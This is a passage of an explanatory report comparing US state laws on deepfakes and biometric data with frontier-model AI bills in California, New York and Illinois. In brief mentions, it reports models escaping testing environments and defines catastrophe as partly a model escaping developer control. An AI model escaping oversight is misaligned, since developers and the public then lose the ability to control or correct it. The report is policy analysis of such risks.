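# US State AI Laws: Deepfake and Biometric Restrictions Compared with the Frontier-Model Bills

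## The two groups of laws and the explanations to be tested

American states regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through two groups of laws. The older laws are use restrictions. Each forbids or sets conditions on a single application of a technology, such as making fake videos of candidates or scanning faces without consent. Illinois passed a law on biometric data in 2008, and 28 states had laws on political deepfakes by January 2026. The newer laws place duties on companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, because these models might cause a catastrophe.

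The frontier bills had more difficulty becoming law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower successor, SB 53, and in December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In their final form, both laws mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents. Neither sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release. There are several plausible explanations for why states restricted frontier models less directly than other technologies.

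### Deepfakes, biometric identifiers and frontier models

Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States*, which tracks the state laws, roughly defines a deepfake as a video, image or audio recording that AI has generated or altered to realistically show something that never happened. People typically make one by training a neural network, a program loosely modeled on the brain, on hundreds or thousands of images until it can reconstruct the patterns in them, usually a face. Sexually explicit deepfakes are the most widely regulated kind, with laws in 46 states by January 2026. The laws on political deepfakes, in 28 states, are more useful to compare with the frontier-model bills because they run into constitutional protections for political speech.

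A biometric identifier is a measurement of the body that can identify a person. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) lists retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry, but excludes photographs. The legislators said they singled out biometric identifiers because people can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint.

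The text of SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later rounds of training. A foundation model has broad training data, general output and many possible tasks. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second without a pause, would need a little under four months to perform that many.

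This compute threshold is a proxy for the capabilities that worry legislators. Nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists, but a developer can estimate its training compute in advance. The proxy is imprecise, and SB 53 acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too. The law also requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large frontier developers" and have heavier duties.

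The frontier-model bills address very large harms. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, used the term "critical harm" and set the casualty threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries.

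### How a state bill becomes law

In California, a bill introduced by a legislator goes first to a committee responsible for its subject. Bills that cost money must also pass a fiscal committee, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. Before each hearing, the legislature prepares an analysis of the bill, which typically lists the organizations for and against it. Committees can amend the text several times. An ordinary bill needs 21 of 40 votes in the Senate and 41 of 80 in the Assembly, and the first house to pass it must agree to any changes the other makes. The governor then normally has 12 days to sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law unsigned, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house.

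SB 53 took just under nine months to go from introduction to signing. According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), it was introduced on January 7, 2025, and passed the Senate on May 28 and the Assembly on September 12. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on September 13 by 29 votes to 8. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

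New York's procedure is similar until both houses have voted. The state constitution gives the governor 10 days to act on a bill, or 30 when the legislature is out of session. But by long custom, legislators hold a bill back until the governor asks for it, according to MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. Both houses had passed the RAISE Act by June 12, 2025, but it reached Hochul only in December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). If she had not acted by the end of the year, the bill would have died by "pocket veto", according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

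The wait gives the governor time to bargain over a chapter amendment, a second bill that the legislature agrees to pass to change the first in return for the governor's signature. The governor, the legislative leaders, the sponsors and their staffs negotiate in private, and the deal has no legal force. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* says it "depends on a handshake". Until the governor signs the second bill, the original text is the law. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) found that Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate. Legislators often prefer an amendment to a veto, since they can still say that their bill passed.

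The rewriting of the RAISE Act was unusually thorough. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording, and that legislators then bargained some stronger measures back in. She signed the original on December 19, 2025, the date of Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The amending bill, S. 8828, repeals the article of law she had signed and replaces it with a new one, according to the New York State Senate's text. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to a law firm's summary, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

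### From disclosure to outright ban

Legal rules differ in how much discretion they leave to companies. Disclosure rules leave the most, because a company may go ahead as long as it tells people. Pennsylvania's S.B. 806, which Governor Josh Shapiro signed in October 2026, is a rule of this kind. According to Sidley (2026), another law firm, it bars advertisers from knowingly or recklessly using AI content that misleads buyers about a product unless they clearly disclose in the ad that AI was involved.

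Consent requirements go further because the person can refuse. Under the Illinois biometric act, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release before it takes a scan.

Required testing or audit comes next. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, not whether its model is safe. California has not required such audits so far. Its SB 813 creates state-approved auditors, but developers do not have to use them, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

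Liability makes a company pay when it breaks a rule. The Illinois biometric act, for example, contains a private right of action, which lets people sue for themselves instead of waiting for the state. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual damages if those are higher. New York's rewritten RAISE Act expressly creates no private right of action.

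A conditional prohibition forbids release only if a stated level of risk is present. The RAISE Act had one when it passed the legislature, barring developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This prohibition was law in New York, at least on paper, for a little over three months, until the amendment replaced the original text.

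An outright ban has no such condition. The Illinois act forbids companies to sell, lease or trade biometric identifiers, even if the person agrees.

The order is only rough, because a million customers with $5,000 claims can worry a company more than a ban that nobody enforces. Many election deepfake laws look like bans, but most of them exempt material that carries a disclosure statement, so in practice they work much like disclosure rules. Ballotpedia counted only three states that prohibited deepfakes in a set period before an election without that exception. It would therefore be wrong to treat the deepfake laws as uniformly tough and the frontier laws as uniformly weak. The frontier laws contrast more sharply with the Illinois biometric act, a single statute that supplies the examples for consent, liability and outright ban.

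### Timeline, 2008 to 2026

| Date | Law or bill | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 2008 | Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Took effect | Illinois General Assembly |
| 2019 | First state deepfake bills | Legislators introduced them | Ballotpedia |
| September 17, 2024 | California AB 2839, on deceptive election ads | Newsom signed it; a federal judge blocked most of it on October 2 | Ballotpedia |
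| September 17, 2024 | California AB 2655, on election deepfakes on large platforms | Newsom signed it; a federal judge barred its enforcement against two platforms in August 2025 | Ballotpedia |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047, on frontier models | Newsom vetoed it | Future of Privacy Forum |
| September 29, 2025 | California SB 53, on frontier models | Newsom signed it | AGORA |
| December 19, 2025 | New York RAISE Act, on frontier models | Hochul signed it, with changes agreed | Axios |
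| March 27, 2026 | RAISE Act chapter amendment | Hochul signed it | DWT |
| July 6, 2026 | Illinois SB 315, on frontier models | Governor JB Pritzker signed it | Levi and colleagues |
| September 9, 2026 | California SB 813, on voluntary AI audits | Newsom signed it | Moses |
| September 9, 2026 | California AB 1405, on a registry of AI auditors | Newsom signed it | Moses |
| October 22, 2026 | Pennsylvania S.B. 806, on AI in advertising | Shapiro signed it | Sidley |

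On November 18, 2026, Newsom's administration recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. It also proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. These proposals, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are not yet law. If the legislature adopts them, California's regulation of frontier models will go beyond transparency.

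### Five explanations

Perhaps the two groups of laws differ because the harms of deepfakes and biometric collection are easier to see. A voter can watch a fake video, and a worker knows when an employer has scanned a fingerprint, whereas the case for SB 1047 rested on disasters that had not happened. If so, frontier rules should become stricter as incidents accumulate, and there are signs of this. California's November proposals followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments, and Daniel Didech, House sponsor of the Illinois bill, cited an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. But the Illinois legislators of 2008 also acted partly on prediction, since they wrote in their findings that the full consequences of biometric technology were "not fully known".

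Critics of the final laws point to the number and power of the opponents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. In New York, the office of Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, complained of "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Illinois complicates this explanation because the industry was divided there. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, supported the bill, including its audits, while the trade group TechNet objected to the audits.

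A more charitable explanation is that nobody knew what to require. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she made the related complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". If this explanation is right, stronger rules should follow once standards and competent auditors exist, and California's laws on auditors look like preparation for that. However, opponents of regulation can claim to be uncertain whether or not they are.

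Constitutional and federal limits could also have pushed legislators toward weaker rules. Under strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a speech law, a state must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. California's AB 2839 faced a First Amendment challenge within weeks. The federal government also threatens frontier laws. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) sets out the likely arguments. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*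 quotes the draft as barring states from "targeting the development of AI models". DWT also expects the argument that a duty to publish a safety framework is itself compelled speech. This complicates the explanation, because states that retreat to transparency rules still face constitutional risk.

The remaining explanation is the governors' own economic and political interests. Newsom and Hochul govern states that want to keep AI companies, and both decided the fate of bills that legislators had already passed. Tech:NYC (2025), a New York industry group, welcomed the RAISE Act's alignment with California's law and thanked Hochul for making the state "home to a vibrant AI ecosystem". But political ambition can also give a governor reason to support regulation. Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for other states, and in November 2026, despite having vetoed SB 1047, he was asking for shutdown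 powers and attacking Trump for leaving regulation to the companies.

Apart from these five, there is the question of whether the early use restrictions made frontier bills easier to pass.

### What the records can show

There is little direct evidence of motives. Successive texts of a bill show exactly what legislators removed and when, but not who asked for the changes. For example, an analysis by a California State Assembly committee lists how SB 53 was narrowed so that smaller developers had to produce only a less demanding report and some incidents counted only if they caused actual harm. These changes are equally consistent with lobbying and with legislators sincerely reconsidering the bill.

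Votes measure support for the text that reached the floor, after the sponsors had made their concessions. A lopsided vote may mean that a bill was popular or that no one objected to it any longer. Polls record what people tell pollsters, but can't show whether those opinions influenced legislators. Governors' messages give only the reasons governors chose to state publicly, and in New York many of the others stay hidden because the bargaining is private. Lobbying records show who spent money and on which bills, but not what would have happened without the spending.

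The judge blocked AB 2839 in October 2024, after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so that ruling cannot have caused the veto. Fear of such rulings might still have contributed.

Comparing states comes closest to a test of cause, but only three states have frontier laws of this kind. New York and Illinois also borrowed heavily from California, so the three laws are closer to one case and two revisions of it than to three independent cases.

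## What deepfake and biometric laws require

Most election deepfake laws define the material they cover, specify the state of mind a distributor must have to violate them, set a period before the vote when they apply, list some exemptions and set a penalty. Small differences in these provisions determine whether a particular fake is legal.

### The parts of an election deepfake law

Most of the laws apply to whoever distributes the fake. The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* makes it a crime to disseminate a deepfake or contract with someone else to do so, and it protects candidates at every level, from federal office down to school districts. Louisiana's June 2026 law excludes federal candidates, so a fake video of someone running for Congress needs no warning there, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements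 go viral* (2026). California's AB 2839 was much broader, also covering fakes of election officials, elected officials, voting machines and ballots, according to its text in the California Legislature's *Elections* (2024).

Minnesota counts a recording as a deepfake only if a reasonable person would believe it and its maker relied on technical means rather than someone's talent for impersonation. The law therefore doesn't cover a crude cartoon of the governor or a comedian imitating the governor's voice.

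States also differ on which media their laws cover. Minnesota and Maryland include sound recordings. Texas covers only a "deep fake video", according to the statutory text reproduced in the National Law Review. A bill in the Texas Legislature would have replaced that phrase with "artificially generated media", which would include audio and written text. But Public Citizen's state-by-state *Tracker* of these bills shows no new election deepfake law in Texas between 2019 and June 2026.

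Someone who shares a fake in good faith usually commits no offense. In Minnesota, a prosecutor must prove that the distributor knew the recording was fake or recklessly ignored the possibility, that the person depicted had not consented, and that the distributor meant to injure a candidate or influence the election. AB 2839 requires "malice", which it defines as knowing that the content is false or recklessly disregarding the truth. Arizona requires actual knowledge, while Colorado also holds reckless distributors liable, according to a memorandum from the Wyoming Legislative Service Office (2024). A few states also penalize distributors who should have known the content was fake.

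Most laws with a time limit apply for the 90 days before an election, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Texas's law applies for 30 days, and Colorado's for 60 days before a primary and 90 before a general election. Minnesota's period begins when absentee voting does, or 90 days before a party's nominating convention. AB 2839 applies from 120 days before the vote and, for fakes of election officials and voting equipment, until 60 days after it, when people may still be disputing the count. Maryland's prohibition, which took effect in June 2026, applies all year.

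In most states a label makes a deepfake lawful, and some laws specify the label's wording and format in detail. Where AB 2839 accepts a label, it must read "This ____ has been manipulated", with "image", "audio" or "video" in the blank. On a video, the label must remain on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text shown. In an audio recording, it must be read aloud at the beginning and end, and every two minutes if the recording is longer than that. Colorado also requires a disclosure in the file's metadata (descriptive data stored inside the file) that identifies the AI tool and gives the date and time of creation.

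Most laws make exceptions for satire, news reporting and online platforms. The Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2026) exempts satire and parody outright, and it exempts newscasts and publications that show a deepfake while telling the audience that it may be deceptive. It also exempts online services when they are protected by Section 230, the federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. Broadcasters need their own exception because federal law requires them to air candidates' ads. Minnesota makes only that exception, so a satirist there has to argue that no reasonable person would believe the clip. AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a label, and the federal judge who blocked most of the bill objected to its effect on satire.

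The maximum penalties range from small fines to years in prison:

| State | Maximum for a first offense | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 90 days and $1,000 | 5 years and $10,000 for a repeat within five years; a convicted state or local candidate forfeits the nomination or office |
| Texas | 1 year and $4,000 | |
| Louisiana | 2 years and $2,000 | Applies if the ad damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters |
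| Maryland | 5 years and $5,000 | |

The Texas figures come from the Montana Legislature's *Statutes Governing the Use of AI in Elections and Campaigns*. The same survey shows that Washington uses only civil remedies, allowing a candidate to sue for damages and for an order to stop publication. Colorado ties its fine to the amount spent promoting the deepfake, as Kuckuk (2025) told Utah legislators in *Deepfakes in Elections*.

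For a candidate in the last weeks of a campaign, the court order matters more than the prison term, since a criminal trial would come long after the vote. In most states the depicted candidate can ask for the order, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). In Maryland only the state can enforce the prohibition, but AB 2839 let anyone sue over a fake they had seen or heard.

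### California's three laws of 2024

California's 2019 law AB 730 barred deceptive audio or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election unless it carried a disclosure. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed three more bills, each aimed at a different group.

AB 2355 requires political committees' ads to carry the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

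AB 2839 applies to anyone who distributes an election communication, and it bans most fakes outright. Labeling a fake makes it legal only if it is satire or if candidates are depicting themselves. For example, an opponent's supporters may not distribute a fake of a candidate saying something the candidate never said, even if they label it.

AB 2655 applies to online platforms with more than a million users in California. In the 120 days before an election, they must remove materially deceptive content within 72 hours of a report, and at other times, they must have procedures for labeling it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024 (AB 2655)*.

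WashU Law records court orders against AB 2839's prohibition and AB 2655's removal duty, but none against AB 2355's disclosure duty. Legislators drafting frontier bills in 2025 could see at least part of this pattern, though nothing in the texts of those bills proves that it influenced them.

### One fake recording in five states

Suppose a campaign volunteer uses AI to make a recording in which the rival candidate for governor admits to taking a bribe. The volunteer posts it 20 days before the general election, with a spoken notice at the beginning and end that AI generated the voice. The rival has not consented.

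In Minnesota this is probably a crime. The statute covers sound recordings, and absentee voting has begun by then. In 2026 mail voting was under way by September 18, more than six weeks before election day, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The volunteer knew that the recording was fake and wanted to influence the election, and the statute has no exception for labeled recordings. The volunteer's lawyer could still argue that a listener who has just heard the notice would not believe the recording, so it is not realistic enough to count as a deepfake. The statute doesn't specify whether to judge realism with or without the label.

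Texas also prohibits election deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, which include day 20. But the offense covers only video, so the volunteer has not committed it. Adding a moving picture of the candidate's face could make the recording a crime.

Maryland's law covers audio deepfakes year-round, and labeling a deepfake is not a defense by itself. Prosecutors there have an additional element to prove: that the deepfake harmed a voter, a potential voter or a petition, or that its maker intended such harm. The law does not define harm. According to the Kansas Press Association's article, by an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically violate the law.

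In Colorado the volunteer may go ahead if the notice is clear and the file's metadata contain the required details, so a spoken notice alone would not be enough. Voters hear the same accusation as in Minnesota, but they are also told that a machine produced it.

Missouri has no election deepfake law, so the volunteer could drop the notice there. A bill passed the state Senate in May 2026 but failed that same month, according to Public Citizen. The candidate could sue for defamation, which would take far longer than 20 days, or complain to the platform that carried the recording. Most large social media platforms have their own disclosure rules for political ads, according to Wiley.

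Two of the three prohibition states might therefore not punish the recording, and in one of those two the volunteer would not need to label it. A state's category is a poor guide to what its law covers.

Disclosure rules are weak in a different way, because they depend on people obeying them and on voters paying attention. The Kansas Press Association reports that by early September 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project had found 164 political ads in that election cycle that used AI, with nearly $80 million spent on them. About seven in ten had no AI disclosure. Not all of these were illegal, since the count includes harmless uses of AI and ads in states without a law. But *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes one that allegedly broke the law. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, ran an ad with AI-generated images of Hochul in conversation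 with New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The ad never mentioned AI, although New York law requires political communications to do so. The state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August.

Labels have a modest effect even when they are present. The Kansas Press Association describes two 2025 experiments with 7,579 Americans on misleading AI-generated images. People who saw warning labels were less likely to believe the claims in the posts. Labels that only identified the content as AI-generated did little to change people's willingness to share it. A separate study found that people rated headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, so labels can also cast doubt on true information.

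### Sexual deepfakes and the makers of the tools

Laws on sexual deepfakes focus on consent and rely very little on labels, because a fake nude image humiliates the person in it even if viewers know it is fake. The Minnesota Legislature's *H.F. No. 1370* (2023) created the state's election deepfake offense, a crime of disseminating sexual deepfakes without consent, and a right for victims to sue. By June 2026, 48 states had laws on nonconsensual deepfakes, AI-generated child sexual abuse material or both, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026). The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images after a complaint.

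A law against disseminating fake sexual images applies only after the images exist, and it can't help someone whose harasser keeps them private. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts testimony that three Minnesota women gave to a House committee in February 2026. They said a man they had known and trusted had made such images of them. One said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and had done the same to more than 80 other women. The memorandum also cites material from RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence organization, which reported that 24 million people had used "nudify" apps in a single month.

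The Minnesota Legislature's *H.F. No. 1606* bans nudification services. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let a user "nudify" an image or video, or do it for the user. To nudify is to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part not shown in the original, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to an identifiable individual. The act also prohibits advertising such a service.

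The act's main exemption is for tools that require technical skill, defined as a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment. A conventional photo editor that takes hours of careful work would presumably qualify, but a program that needs only a photo and the press of a button would not. Davis and Pampuch (2026), in *Nudification technology*, a summary for the Minnesota House, explain that an injured person can recover up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a service that let users make 2,000 such images could owe as much as $1 billion.

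The act does not distinguish between apps built for this purpose and general image generators. Elon Musk's xAI, which offers the Grok Imagine image generator, sued to overturn the act, and a federal appeals court put it on hold on October 2, 2026, two months after it took effect.

Of all the use restrictions, Minnesota's act most resembles a frontier bill, because it makes the company that controls an AI tool responsible for what users do with it. It is much stricter than SB 53 in one respect, since it forbids a result and a company can't comply by publishing its precautions. Minnesota's legislators could write such a rule because they could describe the forbidden output in two sentences, and anyone looking at an image can judge whether it fits. No comparable description exists for a model that might help cause a catastrophe. The act therefore supports the explanation that legislators chose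 transparency for frontier models partly because they did not know what else to require. It fits equally well with the explanation that legislators respond to visible harm, since victims told the committee what had happened to them.

### Biometric laws in Illinois, Texas and Washington

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) applies to private companies. A company must give notice, get a written release, and publish a schedule for keeping and destroying biometric data. It must destroy the data once the original purpose is satisfied or within three years of its last interaction with the person, whichever comes first. It must also protect the data with reasonable care and may not share them without consent, except in a few situations, such as under a warrant. The act exempts government agencies, contractors working for them, and financial institutions subject to federal privacy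 rules.

Texas has a similar but looser law, section 503.001 of its Business and Commerce Code, which has been in its present form since 2009. A company must inform people and get their consent before capturing a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose, but the consent need not be in writing. The company must generally destroy the identifier within a year after the purpose for collecting it ends. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and can seek a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation.

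Washington's 2017 law is narrower. It applies when a company enrolls someone's biometric identifier in a database for a commercial purpose. The company must first give notice, obtain consent or provide a way to prevent later commercial use, so notice alone can sometimes be enough. The law exempts collection for security purposes, and its definition of a biometric identifier excludes data generated from photographs, which leaves out much of face recognition. As in Texas, only the attorney general can sue.

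All three laws regulate collection mainly through notice and consent, and none forbids a company from scanning the face of a customer who consents. They differ most in who can sue. The Texas attorney general first sued under the state's law in February 2022, more than twelve years after it took effect in 2009. In Illinois, private plaintiffs have filed well over a thousand lawsuits.

### What BIPA's private right of action is worth

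Two Illinois Supreme Court rulings made these suits unusually powerful. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the court held that people can sue over violations of their rights under the act without showing any further injury. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), it held 4–3 that a company violates the act every time it scans someone without the required consent.

An employer with 10,000 workers might use fingerprint scanners to record their hours without ever obtaining written releases. If each worker clocks in and out once a day, the employer scans each of them 500 times in about 250 working days, or roughly a year, for a total of 5 million scans. Under the *Cothron* rule, the act's fixed damages could then reach $5 billion if the employer was negligent and $25 billion if it was reckless.

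The legislature changed this in August 2024. Under its amendment, Public Act 103-0769, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, and the person can recover once at most. The number of scans drops out of the calculation:

| Way of counting | Negligent ($1,000) | Intentional or reckless ($5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Per scan, before the amendment | 5,000,000 × $1,000 = $5 billion | 5,000,000 × $5,000 = $25 billion |
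| Per person, since the amendment | 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million | 10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million |

The amendment cut the employer's maximum liability by a factor of 500, the number of scans per worker. The real total could be somewhat higher than the table shows, because passing the fingerprints to another company without consent is a separate violation. It could also be much lower. The *Cothron* majority observed that damages under the act appear to be discretionary, so a judge may award less than the maximum. White Castle, which had estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers, settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million.

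The legislators kept the private right of action. Ten million dollars is still a large sum for an employer that could have avoided the problem with a signed form. The same amendment made the form easier to sign by allowing electronic signatures.

The largest settlements show who has paid, and to whom:

| Company | What the plaintiffs objected to | Settlement | Who sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (2024) | Face recognition in Facebook photos | $1.4 billion | Texas |
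| Google (2025) | Face and voice data, location tracking and private browsing | $1.375 billion | Texas |
| Facebook (approved 2021) | Face recognition in photo tagging | $650 million | Illinois users |
| Google (2022) | Face grouping in Google Photos | $100 million | Illinois users |
| TikTok (approved 2022) | Face data and other privacy claims | $92 million | Users in Illinois and elsewhere |
| BNSF Railway (2024) | Truck drivers' fingerprints at rail yards | $75 million | Drivers |
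| Clearview AI (approved 2025) | A face database built from online photos | A 23% stake in the company, valued at about $52 million | People in the photos |

The BNSF case was the first BIPA claim to reach a jury. In 2022, the jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, and the judge awarded $5,000 for each, or $228 million in total. The judge later threw out the award and ordered a new trial on damages, and the parties settled. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the people whose faces it had collected received a claim on the company's future value.

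The private right of action in Illinois has reached a wider range of companies than the Texas attorney general has, though it has produced less money in the cases listed here. The five private settlements in the table total less than $1 billion, and Texas obtained more than that from Meta alone. But Texas pursued a few of the world's richest companies, while private lawyers in Illinois also sued railroads, restaurant chains and suppliers of time clocks. An ordinary employer in Texas could reasonably expect the attorney general never to notice its fingerprint scanner, while in Illinois any worker could sue, and the fixed damages gave lawyers a financial reason to take the case.

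### Whether other states copied Illinois

Through 2025, no state other than Illinois had enacted a biometric law that combines a private right of action with fixed damages for each violation. Legislators in several states, including New York, introduced bills modeled on the Illinois law, but none passed.

Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 counts biometric data as health data. People can sue under the state's consumer protection law, but they must prove an injury to their business or property, and the act sets no fixed damages. A worker whose employer scanned a fingerprint without permission would have trouble proving such a loss. About twenty states have passed general privacy laws that treat biometric data as sensitive. Most of these laws require consent before a company uses the data, and they leave enforcement of that requirement to state officials.

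Two cities have gone further than their states. New York City lets customers sue shops and restaurants for $500 to $5,000 per violation if the business collects biometric data without posting a sign or sells the data. Portland, Oregon, forbids private businesses to use face recognition in places open to the public, and lets people sue for $1,000 a day.

Other legislatures knew the Illinois act well and declined to follow it. Possible reasons include industry opposition and the size of the awards, which worried Illinois legislators enough that they rewrote their own law. Because only Illinois had fully adopted private enforcement, sponsors of the frontier bills could not cite it as a spreading practice.

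### Limits on police face recognition

BIPA exempts government agencies, so it does not limit the police. Other states have passed separate laws on police use of face recognition, and most set conditions on it without banning it. Since 2020, Minnesota has required police to get a warrant before using a drone with face recognition, according to MultiState's *Minnesota AI Policy Overview* (2024). Maine's 2021 law, among the strictest, prohibits most government use of face surveillance, but police investigating a serious crime may ask the state's motor vehicle bureau or the FBI to run a search if they have probable cause.

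Washington's 2020 law requires public agencies to publish an accountability report before using face recognition, and generally to get a warrant before using it for ongoing surveillance. Vendors must allow independent tests of the technology's accuracy and of any unfair differences in performance between groups. These reporting and testing duties resemble parts of the frontier bills, and Washington adopted them almost four years before SB 1047 was introduced.

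In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using face recognition unless the legislature had specifically authorized it. In 2022, it replaced that rule with a list of permitted uses and a minimum accuracy standard. The software must correctly identify people at least 98% of the time in an evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with minimal variation between demographic groups.

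Virginia could set a numerical performance standard because NIST had been testing face recognition for years. Legislators writing frontier bills had no established test of whether a model was safe to release. The Virginia law is good evidence that state legislatures will regulate an AI system's performance directly when there is already a way to measure it.

### Bans, labels and consent

In June 2026, 31 states had election deepfake laws. Of these, 28 had disclosure rules and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) had prohibitions, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by the Kansas Press Association. MultiState also lists Oregon as having a prohibition, but a Montana Legislature memorandum describes Oregon's law as a disclaimer requirement. The National Conference count includes California among the disclosure states, although AB 2839 prohibited most fakes.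 Reclassifying California would add a fourth ban, but Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) lists California and Hawaii as the two states whose laws judges have permanently blocked. On any of these counts, at least six in seven states with a law chose disclosure.

Sexual deepfake laws mostly prohibit conduct, but that conduct is usually lawful if the person depicted consents. The biometric laws of Illinois, Texas and Washington also rely on notice and consent. The main exception is Illinois's ban on selling biometric data. Minnesota's nudification act is one of the few use restrictions that apply even with a label or consent, since its text has no exception for users who nudify their own pictures.

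Transparency duties for frontier models have plenty of precedent in state law, but disclosure works differently in the deepfake and biometric laws than in the frontier-model bills. A label on a fake recording warns voters as they watch or listen to it, and a consent form lets a worker refuse a biometric scan. A safety framework on a developer's website gives no such choice to the people a catastrophe would harm. It can protect them only if regulators, journalists or outside researchers read it and can make the company change its practices.

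## How the frontier bills changed from draft to draft

The earliest frontier bills, SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, forbade developers to release a model that was too dangerous, and did not depend on outsiders reading a developer's safety framework. The laws that followed have no such ban. Five texts show the change. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) is SB 1047 as Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024. The legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the version that had passed both houses by August 29. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) has the text that Newsom signed in September 2025. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the rewritten RAISE Act of March 2026.

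### Conditional prohibitions

None of the five texts bans frontier models. Each allows a developer that meets its conditions to train a model above the compute threshold and sell access to it.

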